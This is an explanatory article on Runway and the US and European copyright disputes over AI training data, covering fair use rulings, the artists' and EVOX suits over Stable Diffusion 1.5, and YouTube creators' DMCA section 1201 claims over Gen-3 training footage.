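# Runway, Cristóbal Valenzuela and the copyright disputes over AI training data

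## Runway and the law on training with copyrighted work

Runway is a New York company that makes AI software for generating video from a typed description, a still image or an existing clip. Cristóbal Valenzuela, its chief executive, founded it in 2018 with Alejandro Matamala and Anastasis Germanidis. The three had met at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, a graduate course for artists and technologists. The company grew out of Valenzuela's thesis project there, a tool that let artists run machine learning models without writing code. At first it was mostly a catalogue of models that other people had built and released.

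Over the next few years Runway added video editing tools, such as one that cuts a figure out of its background, and began building its own models. Its researchers helped develop Stable Diffusion, an image generator released openly in 2022. In 2023 the company released Gen-1, which restyles existing footage, and Gen-2, which makes short clips from text. Gen-3 followed in June 2024 and Gen-4 in March 2025.

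Google, Nvidia and Salesforce invested in Runway in 2023, at a reported valuation of about $1.5 billion. In February 2026, the investment firm General Atlantic led a $315 million round, in which Nvidia invested again, that valued Runway at $5.3 billion. Visual artists and, since 2026, YouTube creators are suing the company over its training data, the images and videos it used to adjust its models' parameters. Such suits depend largely on fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission.

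### Where the copying happens

A film-maker might post a video clip online and also sell licences to it as stock footage. A company that wants to train a video generator on the clip first downloads it, which makes a copy. The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, so the company may have infringed before any training begins. If the company bypassed a technical lock to get the file, the film-maker may also have a separate anti-circumvention claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

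Engineers then use software to cut the clip into shots, resize the frames, attach a caption and usually convert each shot into a compressed numerical code, which reduces the computing power needed for training. The company may keep several of these versions on its servers for years. Each version is another copy, and a company must separately justify keeping copies for purposes other than training.

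Most image and video generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to the encoded clip and the model predicts what noise was added. The program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce it. After many repetitions over millions of clips, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce footage that fits a prompt. The computer has to hold the clip in memory during training, so this stage involves copying too. Afterwards, the clip usually can't be recovered from the parameters. But models do memorise some works, especially ones that appear many times in the training data, and lawyers disagree about whether the parameters then count as a copy.

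Finally, there may be a further infringement if the generator's output is substantially similar to the film-maker's own shot. Copyright does not cover style, subject or technique, so a new clip of different waves and a different wall, in the same grey light and with the same slow pan, does not infringe just because the model learned how such shots look from the film-maker's work.

### Fair use applied to one clip

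A company that copied the clip can still win if it proves fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together rather than tally.

Judges usually begin with the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use counts as "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character and does not simply substitute for the original. The company would argue that the film-maker shot the clip for people to watch, while the company used it to teach a model how water moves. The film-maker would reply that the company uses the finished product to sell wave footage to the same customers. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) supports the film-maker's argument. The Supreme Court held that a Warhol portrait licensed to a magazine had substantially the same purpose as the photograph it was based on, and that a new look did not by itself excuse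 the commercial use. Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, relies on *Warhol* in a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, and argues that AI training has no transformative purpose.

The nature of the copied work matters less. It favours the film-maker, because creative footage gets stronger protection than a table of tide times. The company gets a little help from the fact that the clip was already public.

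The company copied all forty seconds. Copying an entire work normally counts against a defendant, but courts have excused it where the purpose required it. In 2015, an appeals court found it fair for Google to scan entire books to build a search tool that showed readers only snippets.

That leaves the effect on the clip's market or value, where the film-maker could claim three kinds of loss. Customers might use near copies from the generator instead of the clip. The company might have paid for a training licence but did not. Generated wave footage might become so plentiful that the price of all such footage falls, even though none of it copies the clip. The first loss counts as harm on any view, but judges have disagreed about the other two.

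### The appeals ruling in Ross

The first US appeals ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026, in a case that did not involve AI-generated content. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train the engine, ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write and place above each opinion.

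Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in 2020. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment, a ruling without trial where no material fact is in dispute. He held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair use. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the matter "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because the headnotes were original enough for protection and ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with Thomson Reuters.

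ROSS's best argument was that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court accepted that this made a slight difference but found the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find law, and ROSS used them to build a product with the same purpose.

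Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes how the judges weighed the remaining factors. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped ROSS slightly. ROSS had copied only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges regarded each one as a complete work. They also thought ROSS had needed none of them, since it could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Market harm counted against ROSS because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

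Some of this reasoning would favour the film-maker if applied to the harbour clip. A video generator, like ROSS's engine, can serve the customers of the people whose work trained it, and a company that could have trained on licensed footage would have trouble arguing that the copying was necessary. Other parts apply less well. ROSS's engine only returned existing text, whereas a video generator produces new footage. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that ROSS also competed more directly with the owner of the copied material than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do.

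Commentators interpreted the decision according to the side they favored. Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took it as a warning to the whole industry. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use and criticized its treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, went furthest, reporting a rule that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. The holding as Montgomery-Reeves states it is much narrower and rests on similar purpose and direct competition.

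### Books, pirated copies and market dilution

AI companies won on the issue of training in the two best-known rulings on generative models. Federal trial judges in San Francisco issued both rulings in the same week of June 2025, in cases about language models trained on books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered Anthropic's uses of books separately. He held that training its Claude models on them was highly transformative and fair, and that buying printed books and scanning them to replace the paper copies was also fair. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent central library, whether or not it trained on them. Alsup treated that library separately from training and found that it was not fair use. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, so he did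 not have to rule on outputs.

The claim over the pirated library was heading for trial as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, and the class covered nearly half a million books. Record of Record's *Bartz v. Anthropic fairness hearing* notes that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work by the Authors Guild's figure. According to Mills, the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic had already won on training, and the claim that survived Alsup's ruling was about acquiring and keeping pirated copies. A settlement sets no precedent, although Mills calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

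Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models. He too found the use highly transformative and, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), concluded that the plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They could not do so because their evidence showed that Llama would reproduce no more than about fifty words of any of their books, and Chhabria rejected their claim to lost licence fees.

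Chhabria then described an argument, market dilution, that he thought could have won. A model trained on books can produce huge numbers of competing books, which shrinks the market for the originals even if it doesn't copy a sentence from them. He expected the argument to succeed in many cases, and to matter more for ordinary romance or spy novels than for the work of a famous author whom readers seek out by name. The thirteen authors had barely raised it and had offered no meaningful evidence for it, so Meta won on that record. Stock footage seems similarly vulnerable to dilution, because buyers often want a harbour in a storm and do not much care who filmed it.

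Alsup had dismissed the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, which copyright law does not prevent. Chhabria answered that a machine able to turn out countless works in moments is nothing like a class of schoolchildren. Chhabria's argument is stronger, at least on the economics, because the number of works affects their price. It is less clear whether the statute covers that kind of loss, since dilution comes from works that do not infringe, and copyright has traditionally not protected authors from lawful competition.

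### What remains unsettled

It is equally unsettled whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against ROSS. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count it. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner could always have charged for the disputed use, so treating the missing fee as harm would make market harm count against every defendant. Rights holders reply that the argument is no longer circular once buyers are actually paying for licences, and each new licence an AI company signs supports that reply. The Copyright Alliance makes this case in its OpenAI brief, citing a 1994 appeals ruling in which Texaco lost partly because its researchers could have bought licences for the journal articles they photocopied.

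The judges also disagree about how to treat pirated training copies. Alsup assessed the pirated library separately from the training. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate sites as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose, though he left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them. A video company accused of training on pirated films would therefore have reason to prefer Chhabria's approach. However, JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) warns that neither decision broadly protects a company from liability for how it acquired or kept its data.

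None of these cases involved images or video, and none binds the judge in the artists' suit against Runway, because that suit is in California, outside the Third Circuit's territory, and trial judges' rulings do not bind other judges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that the US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training uses may be fair and others not.

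*Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), a post on the case-tracking blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, identifies *Concord Music v. Anthropic* as the most likely source of another fair use decision in 2026. That suit, brought by music publishers, has a hearing set for July 15. The consolidated suits against OpenAI in New York are moving more slowly. Judge Sidney Stein gave the parties until November 6, 2026, to file their final summary judgment briefs.

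## The artists' lawsuit over Stable Diffusion

Runway was not originally a defendant in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. In January 2023, three visual artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in San Francisco. Stability AI, a London start-up, had launched Stable Diffusion the previous August, and the other two companies offered image generators of their own. It is not clear why the artists left Runway out. Stability was the obvious company to sue because it had paid for the computing and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, did most of the public talking about the model.

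Judge William Orrick dismissed most of that complaint in October 2023, calling it "defective in numerous respects" in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*. He allowed only the claim that Stability had copied images for training to proceed, and he told the artists to explain what each company had done. A month later, their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) added seven artists as plaintiffs and Runway as a defendant. It alleged that Runway and Stability had worked together on Stable Diffusion and had each downloaded billions of copyrighted images without permission. It also alleged that both companies gave the model away and built it into products they sold.

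Ortiz brought an infringement claim against Runway but not against the other companies, because Runway was added to the suit later. US copyright owners normally have to register their copyrights before they sue, and Ortiz had registered hers only after the first complaint.

### Runway's part in the model

Stable Diffusion grew out of a paper on "latent diffusion" that five researchers posted in December 2021. Four worked at German universities, and the fifth, Patrick Esser, listed Runway as his affiliation. The researchers ran the diffusion process on a compressed version of each picture instead of on its pixels, then used a decoder to turn the result back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 786,000 numbers, is compressed to a grid of about 16,000 numbers. This reduction let people run the model on a home graphics card.

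Publishing a method does not infringe copyright. The claims against Runway centre on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version of the model that Runway released in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Its documentation lists Esser and Robin Rombach, the paper's lead author, as the developers. According to the documentation, version 1.5 started from the parameters of version 1.2 and was trained for another 595,000 steps. The training images came from part of LAION-5B, the largest of the LAION datasets of links to captioned web images.

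In October 2022, Stability asked Hugging Face to take down version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, replied on the site that the release continued research Runway had created and published, and he named Esser and Rombach as the model's developers. He also thanked Stability for donating the computing power to retrain the original model.

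### Copying for training

Runway moved to dismiss parts of the amended complaint in early 2024. Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 12, 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. A claim that survives may still fail for lack of evidence, and Orrick did not find that Runway had infringed anything. Matthew Butterick, one of the artists' lawyers, made a similar point in *The end of the beginning*: "it only means we get to start."

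The simplest claim concerns training. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion links and captions but no pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it must first download the pictures. *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant Runway AI, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) alleges that Runway downloaded them between April and October 2022, and quotes Runway's own statement that LAION-5B was the training dataset for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The artists had searched LAION for their names and found 121 of their images, including 84 covered by their copyright registrations.

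Runway did not ask Orrick to dismiss the claim of direct infringement. Its lawyers accepted that the artists had "stated" such a claim by alleging that Runway acquired copies of billions of images, including their own. The artists' lawyers called that a concession, but Runway had conceded only that the allegation was adequate, and it could still dispute the facts and argue fair use.

The parties reported in their *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) that Runway had handed over more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data from its own possession. A list of nearly six billion links and captions takes up roughly a terabyte, so most of the rest is presumably images. If it is, Runway may find it hard to dispute that it copied images, and its defence to the training claim will rest almost entirely on fair use.

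### Whether the model contains the pictures

The artists also allege that version 1.5 is itself an infringing copy or derivative work of its training images. Runway's lawyers named this the "Model Theory". The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which someone has fixed a work and from which people can perceive it, with a machine if necessary. The artists compare the file of parameters to a DVD, which contains a film that nobody can see by looking at the disc.

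The artists' most quotable evidence came from Mostaque, who had said that Stable Diffusion, a two-gigabyte file, was made from 100,000 gigabytes of pictures and could "recreate" any of them. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the English-language part of LAION-5B alone has about two billion images, and two gigabytes leaves about one byte for each, enough for a single letter of text. Runway's lawyers were right on the arithmetic when they replied that the idea strained credulity.

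Research on memorisation gives the artists firmer support. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closely related to Runway's version, to generate near copies of some training images. But DeviantArt pointed out that the researchers had tested 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images and found only 109 near copies, or about 0.03%. The result shows that the model stores some pictures, but not that it stores any of these artists' pictures, and most images in the dataset appear far less often than the ones tested.

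In their own tests of Runway's tools, the artists added their names to plain prompts such as "chef" and "teacher" and got pictures that recalled each artist's work. They also put pictures by seven of the artists into Runway's Image Variation feature, which turns a picture into a numerical description and generates new pictures from it. Runway answered that the results of the text prompts were "remarkably dissimilar" to any registered work, and compared the second test to accusing a photocopier of infringement. The artists replied that a photocopier copies the page in front of it, whereas Image Variation keeps none of the original pixels, so any protected detail in the result must come from the model.

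Neither test is strong evidence that the model stores pictures. A model can learn an artist's style, which copyright doesn't protect, from many pictures without retaining any one of them. The Image Variation test supports the artists slightly better, but the numerical description contains a lot of information about the picture the user put in.

Runway argued more broadly that a statistical model "is not an image" and so cannot be a copy of one. Orrick did not dismiss the claim on that ground, reasoning that a work can exist in a different medium and that storing it as mathematics does not by itself rule out infringement. Because language models and image generators work differently, he also declined to follow Judge Chhabria, who had dismissed a similar derivative-work theory against Meta in 2023. But he left the artists' other theories of direct infringement for summary judgment, writing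 that he did not need to decide them because Runway was not contesting the training claim.

The artists also say that Runway distributed their works by offering version 1.5 for download on GitHub and Hugging Face. Orrick let this theory go forward too, but it depends on the model theory, because sharing the file distributed a picture only if the file contains a copy of it. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, about two weeks after Orrick's order, without a public explanation.

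### The rulings in London and Munich

Two European courts gave opposite answers to the storage question in November 2025. In the London case, which was about Stable Diffusion, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file, but rejected Getty's argument, holding that Stable Diffusion's parameters neither store nor reproduce the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

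A week after her ruling, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had used short, simple prompts to get ChatGPT to return the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word. The judges concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the parameters therefore contained reproductions of them, even if only as probabilities spread through the model.

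The two courts disagree about the law to some extent, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced nine particular texts. Neither ruling binds Orrick. If he takes a similar view of what counts as proof, the artists will need to get version 1.5 to produce recognisable copies of their own registered pictures. Their best candidates would be pictures that people have reposted widely, perhaps Andersen's web comics.

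Having to prove that the model memorised particular pictures would also make a class action harder. The artists estimate that the proposed class has millions of members, and a model that memorised one member's picture may have kept nothing of another's. The companies already plan to oppose certification, arguing that individual questions outweigh common ones. The training claim suits a class much better, because Runway would have downloaded everyone's pictures in the same way.

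Getty is also suing Stability in California. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the same federal district as Orrick, let most of that case proceed in April 2026. The case covers more than 12 million photographs and, unlike the London trial, also covers their use in training.

### Encouraging others to infringe

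The last copyright claim against Runway is induced infringement, which means intentionally encouraging others to infringe. In the leading case, *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps.

The artists relied mainly on Runway's conduct. Runway gave version 1.5 away on two popular sites, under a licence that let anyone use it, and built it into AI Magic Tools, its commercial image generator. The artists knew of no attempt by Runway to filter out infringing uses, and they alleged that users were telling each other which artists the models could imitate. Runway replied that the artists had not identified a single infringing act by a user and that the damaging statements all came from executives at Stability. Runway had a fair point about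 the statements, but Orrick found the allegations sufficient. He reasoned that if Runway had helped train the model, it knew that the model used the training images, and it had then offered the model for download and sold products containing it.

That reasoning has looked weaker since March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won a verdict against Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that knowledge was not enough. A provider must intend people to use its service for infringement, and a plaintiff can show this only by proving that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it. The artists' 2024 brief relied partly on older appeals court rulings that let judges infer intent when a company knowingly fails to prevent infringement, and *Cox* seems to rule out that inference.

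The artists can still try to prove inducement under *Grokster*, but they need evidence that Runway itself promoted infringing uses. They told Orrick in 2024 that they had no internal messages to show him because they could not yet demand any. Runway has since produced nearly 23,000 documents, and the claim may well depend on what is in them. Arguing that Runway tailored Stable Diffusion to infringement looks harder, since people can use it to make pictures that resemble no existing work.

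Inducement also depends partly on whether the model contains copies. If it does, everyone who downloads the file makes another copy, and Runway meant people to download it. But then the artists could hold Runway directly liable for distributing their works, and inducement would add little. If the model contains no copies, the artists have to find users who generated infringing pictures and show that Runway encouraged them. Orrick noted the overlap between the two claims and left it for summary judgment.

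### What Orrick dismissed, and the timetable

Two other claims against Runway failed, including one under section 1202 of the DMCA, which protects copyright information such as signatures and watermarks and is separate from the anti-circumvention rule in section 1201. The artists said that Runway's training process removed this information and that the model's licence gave false information by naming Rombach and Esser as copyright holders. Orrick held that a removal claim requires an identical copy with the information missing, and the artists had not alleged that Stable Diffusion produced an identical copy of any of their works. He also found that the licence's copyright notice covered the software, not anybody's art. He dismissed the section 1202 claims permanently.

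He also dismissed a claim that Runway had unjustly enriched itself, because state law cannot be used to bring what is really a copyright claim. He gave the artists one more chance to rewrite the claim, but they did not. By the time of the *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2024), eight artists remained, with one count of direct infringement and one of inducement against Runway. In January 2026 the artists asked to amend their complaint a third time, but the new evidence they wanted to add concerned Midjourney and DeviantArt.

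The case has moved slowly. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, gave the trial date as September 8, 2026. In early 2026 the artists wanted four more months, partly because they were struggling to find a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify. The companies blamed the artists' lawyers for the delays. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Orrick gave the artists about three months and moved the summary judgment hearing from November 4, 2026, to February 17, 2027. At that hearing, he is likely to consider for the first time whether Runway's training was fair use.

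### The car photographs

Runway now faces a second suit over Stable Diffusion, and a hearing in that case may come first. EVOX Productions, a small California company that photographs nearly every car model sold in the United States, sued Stability, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in Los Angeles on July 2, 2026. EVOX's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges that LAION's datasets contain links to more than 100,000 of the company's photographs. It claims direct infringement through training, outputs and distribution, as well as contributory infringement and a violation of section 1202.

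EVOX has some advantages over the artists. It sues only for itself, so it does not need a judge to certify a class. It also has an established licensing business, with customers such as Kelley Blue Book and TrueCar, and says it has spent more than $54 million on its library. That business could help it show market harm, since a dealer who can generate a clean studio picture of a car may not pay for a photograph. EVOX also says that its websites used robots.txt, a file listing the pages automated programs should avoid, and that its terms of service banned scraping.

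Stability, Runway and DeviantArt moved to dismiss EVOX's suit on October 12, 2026. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) sets out Stability's arguments and reports that the other two companies make similar ones. Stability contends that training on the photographs was fair use as a matter of law. Orrick refused to decide that question without evidence when DeviantArt raised it in 2024, but a different judge is hearing EVOX's case. Stability also relies on *Cox* to contest the contributory infringement claim.

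Stability responds to the claim over outputs by arguing that EVOX is trying to own a "look" of white backgrounds, fixed camera heights and studio lighting. In its complaint, EVOX describes its creative contribution in much the same terms, adding the angle of the wheels and the soft shadow under the car. Stability's argument is a good one where a generated picture shares only those features, but it does not address EVOX's claim that the companies copied whole photographs for training.

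The filing deadline could be a bigger obstacle for EVOX. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stability says that its model and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. EVOX might answer that the artists' case paused the deadline. Under a 1974 Supreme Court ruling, a proposed class action generally pauses it for people who would belong to the class, and the artists' 2023 complaint proposed a class of American owners of registered works in LAION-5B. The artists added Runway as a defendant in November 2023, only about 13 months after it released version 1.5.

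According to PayAuthors, Runway and DeviantArt also say that they did not train the model. The artists accept this for DeviantArt, but Runway's claim is hard to reconcile with the history of version 1.5. A Runway researcher was one of the two named developers, Valenzuela publicly thanked Stability for the computing power used to retrain the model, and Runway later turned over 60 terabytes of LAION data.

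The argument may be correct for other versions of Stable Diffusion, since the artists attribute versions 2.0 and XL to Stability. Runway could also argue that version 1.5 began with parameters it had not trained from scratch, and that the work ran on computers Stability paid for. But 595,000 further steps of training on LAION pictures required copies of those pictures, and if Runway did not make them, it would have to explain who did. The hearing on the motions is set for January 11, 2027.

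## The leaked Gen-3 spreadsheet and the YouTube creators' lawsuits

Runway had named LAION as the training dataset for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the artists suing the company could search it for their own pictures. Runway did not name the datasets it used for Gen-3. When the model came out in June 2024, TechCrunch asked Anastasis Germanidis, a Runway co-founder, where the training data had come from. He said only that an in-house team oversaw training and that the company used "curated, internal datasets".

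On July 25, 2024, 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* described a leaked internal spreadsheet of training data for Gen-3, which Runway called Jupiter before its release. The spreadsheet had 14 sheets and listed thousands of YouTube videos. Some came from the channels of companies such as Disney, Netflix, Pixar and Sony, and others from individual creators, including Casey Neistat and Marques Brownlee. A separate sheet listed sources outside YouTube, including sites offering pirated films.

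A former employee told 404 Media that staff across the company had helped to find good channels. Runway then gave the list to automated software, which downloaded the videos and took steps to avoid detection, according to the former employee. Without this account, the spreadsheet could have been just a list of footage that somebody hoped to use. 404 Media could not confirm that Runway had trained on every listed video. Engineers often discard much of what they collect, for instance because a clip is blurry or covered in text.

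Germanidis's answer to TechCrunch is compatible with the leak, since picking YouTube channels by hand is also a way to curate a dataset. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had already told Bloomberg in April 2024 that it would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms if OpenAI had used YouTube videos to train its video generator Sora.

The pirated films could be a more serious problem for Runway than the YouTube videos, given that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books. But the films' owners would have to sue, and they would need evidence that Runway had downloaded their films and not just listed a site that carried them.

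### Prompting Gen-3 with creators' names

404 Media also tested Gen-3 by entering the names of creators from the spreadsheet, and got clips that resembled those creators or their work. The same prompts did not produce similar resemblances in Gen-2, the older model.

In the test, Gen-3 imitated the creators but Gen-2 did not. This suggests that Runway added footage of them, with captions or titles that named them, after Gen-2 and before Gen-3, which fits the spreadsheet well. If both models had imitated the creators, the likeness could have come from material that Runway had been using for years.

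The test does not show which footage Gen-3 learned from, though. Famous YouTubers also appear in interviews, advertisements and other people's uploads, and a model could learn their faces from any of those. Gen-3 was also a better model in general and may have followed names more closely for that reason. A stronger test would have included equally famous creators who were not on the list. If Gen-3 had imitated the listed creators much better than the others, the difference would have been hard to explain unless Runway had used the spreadsheet. Prompts also cannot show how Runway obtained a file, which is the main issue in the later lawsuits.

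### The Atlantic's video datasets

In September 2025 Alex Reisner of The Atlantic published an investigation into the YouTube videos in AI training datasets. The magazine released a tool that let creators search the datasets for their own work, and gave Runway's Gen-3 data its own page. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces the magazine's warning that a listed video may never have been used for training, because companies can leave videos out when they develop their products.

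The investigation covered more than 15 million videos. David Gardner, a YouTube creator who later sued Runway, cites that figure in his complaint, writing that companies "including" Runway scraped 15 million videos. The figure is a total for datasets associated with many developers, so it does not show how many videos Runway took.

### Three proposed class actions

Three YouTube creators or their companies sued Runway within ten days in February 2026. Ace Cam, which runs the channel Random Golf Club, filed first, in New York on February 18. Gardner followed in Los Angeles on February 23. Businessing LLC sued four days later. It is the company of Ali Spagnola, who makes comedy, music and fitness videos for about 2.6 million subscribers. According to AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc*, the company alleges that Runway downloaded more than 1,200 of her videos. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube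 Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) reports that the company accuses Runway of bypassing both access and copy controls on videos.

In *Class Action Complaint*, Gardner (2026) proposes a nationwide class that he thinks has more than a million members. His main claim is under section 1201 of the DMCA, and he adds claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment under California law, but he does not sue for copyright infringement. The unjust enrichment claim may not survive, since Judge Orrick dismissed the artists' unjust enrichment claim as essentially a copyright claim. Brittain, in *YouTuber sues Runway AI in latest copyright class action over AI training*, reported for Reuters that Runway did not immediately comment on Gardner's suit.

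Gardner's complaint adds little to the public evidence. His account of the downloading comes from the former employee whom 404 Media interviewed, and he cites The Atlantic for its scale. He also notes that YouTube lets outside AI companies train on a creator's videos only if the creator opts in. But YouTube introduced that setting in December 2024, six months after Runway released Gen-3, so it could not have applied to the model's original training. YouTube's older ban on unauthorised downloading is more relevant.

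Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sits in Manhattan, combined the Ace Cam and Businessing suits in an *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Consolidate Actions* (2026), filed on March 27, and gave the plaintiffs 45 days to file a joint complaint. AI Law Wiki lists Gardner's suit as part of the same consolidation, but the order does not include it. Law360's *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc* (2026) shows that Gardner's case went to Judge Dolly Gee in Los Angeles. Kaplan's order would apply to it only if it moved to New York, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *ace cam v runway ai* predicted.

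### Why the creators chose section 1201

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, when film and record companies feared that people would break the encryption on discs and downloads. It forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work or bypassing the measure without the copyright owner's authority.

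The violation occurs when someone bypasses the lock, so a company that did this to download a video and deleted it the next day, without training on it, could still be liable. The Atlantic's warning that developers may leave listed videos out of training is therefore less of a problem for these plaintiffs than it would be in a suit over training. They have to prove that Runway bypassed a lock to download their videos, and Runway's own records may show whether it downloaded them.

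Creators also avoid the registration rule that delayed Karla Ortiz's claim in the artists' case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *DMCA strikes yet again* notes that a section 1201 claim doesn't require copyright registration but still offers statutory damages. These are sums set by law that a plaintiff can claim without proving a financial loss. The exemption matters to someone like Spagnola because few people who post several videos a week register each one with the Copyright Office.

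Suing under Section 1201 is also attractive because Runway may not be able to rely on fair use. The section states that it does not affect defences to copyright infringement, "including fair use". Runway could argue that Congress meant to preserve the defence. The creators could answer that bypassing a lock is a separate violation, so a defence to infringement does not apply to it.

The creators have the stronger argument on this point in New York. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for decrypting DVDs, the federal appeals court there rejected the claim that section 1201 excuses circumvention whenever the later use of the work is fair. The federal appeals court for California held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that a plaintiff need not connect the circumvention to any infringement, but it left open whether fair use might sometimes be a defence. Runway would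 therefore have more room to argue fair use if Gardner's case stays in Los Angeles.

### Does YouTube control access or only copying?

The creators' case depends on whether YouTube's measures control access to videos or only copying. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains that section 1201 covers both kinds of technology. The law bans trafficking in tools for defeating either kind, but it bans the act of circumvention only for access controls. If YouTube's measures control only copying, Runway did not violate section 1201 simply by using a program to get around them.

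Most of the argument concerns what lawyers call YouTube's "rolling cipher". In general terms, YouTube scrambles part of the information that leads to a video file and regularly changes the scrambling. Its player unscrambles the information when somebody presses play, so the viewer can watch the video but doesn't get a file to keep.

Udio (2025), the maker of an AI music generator, argued that such a measure only controls copying. Record companies had accused Udio of taking songs from YouTube. Anyone with a web browser can watch most YouTube videos without a password or payment, so on this view the public already has access and the cipher only makes it harder to keep a copy. In a 2004 case about printer cartridges, another appeals court said that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door has no lock.

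The record companies replied, in UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2025), that the cipher controls both access and copying. Gardner makes a similar argument about YouTube as a whole, saying that someone who downloads a video's file gains access to something YouTube does not offer. Viewers may stream the video, but YouTube withholds the file, and even paying subscribers can save videos only inside YouTube's app, for up to 29 days offline.

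Both sides have a reasonable case. The statute helps the creators because it defines an access control as a measure that ordinarily requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to gain access, and YouTube's player must carry out such a process even for ordinary viewers. But the player does this automatically for everyone, and the viewer's computer receives much the same data whether it streams a video or saves it, so the difference between the stream and the file is smaller than Gardner suggests.

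His weakest argument is that YouTube's terms of service are an "effective technological measure". The terms may forbid downloading, but a contract is not a technology and does not physically prevent it. YouTube could perhaps sue for breach of contract, but the creators need to identify something Runway's software had to get past, such as the cipher or a system for blocking automated requests.

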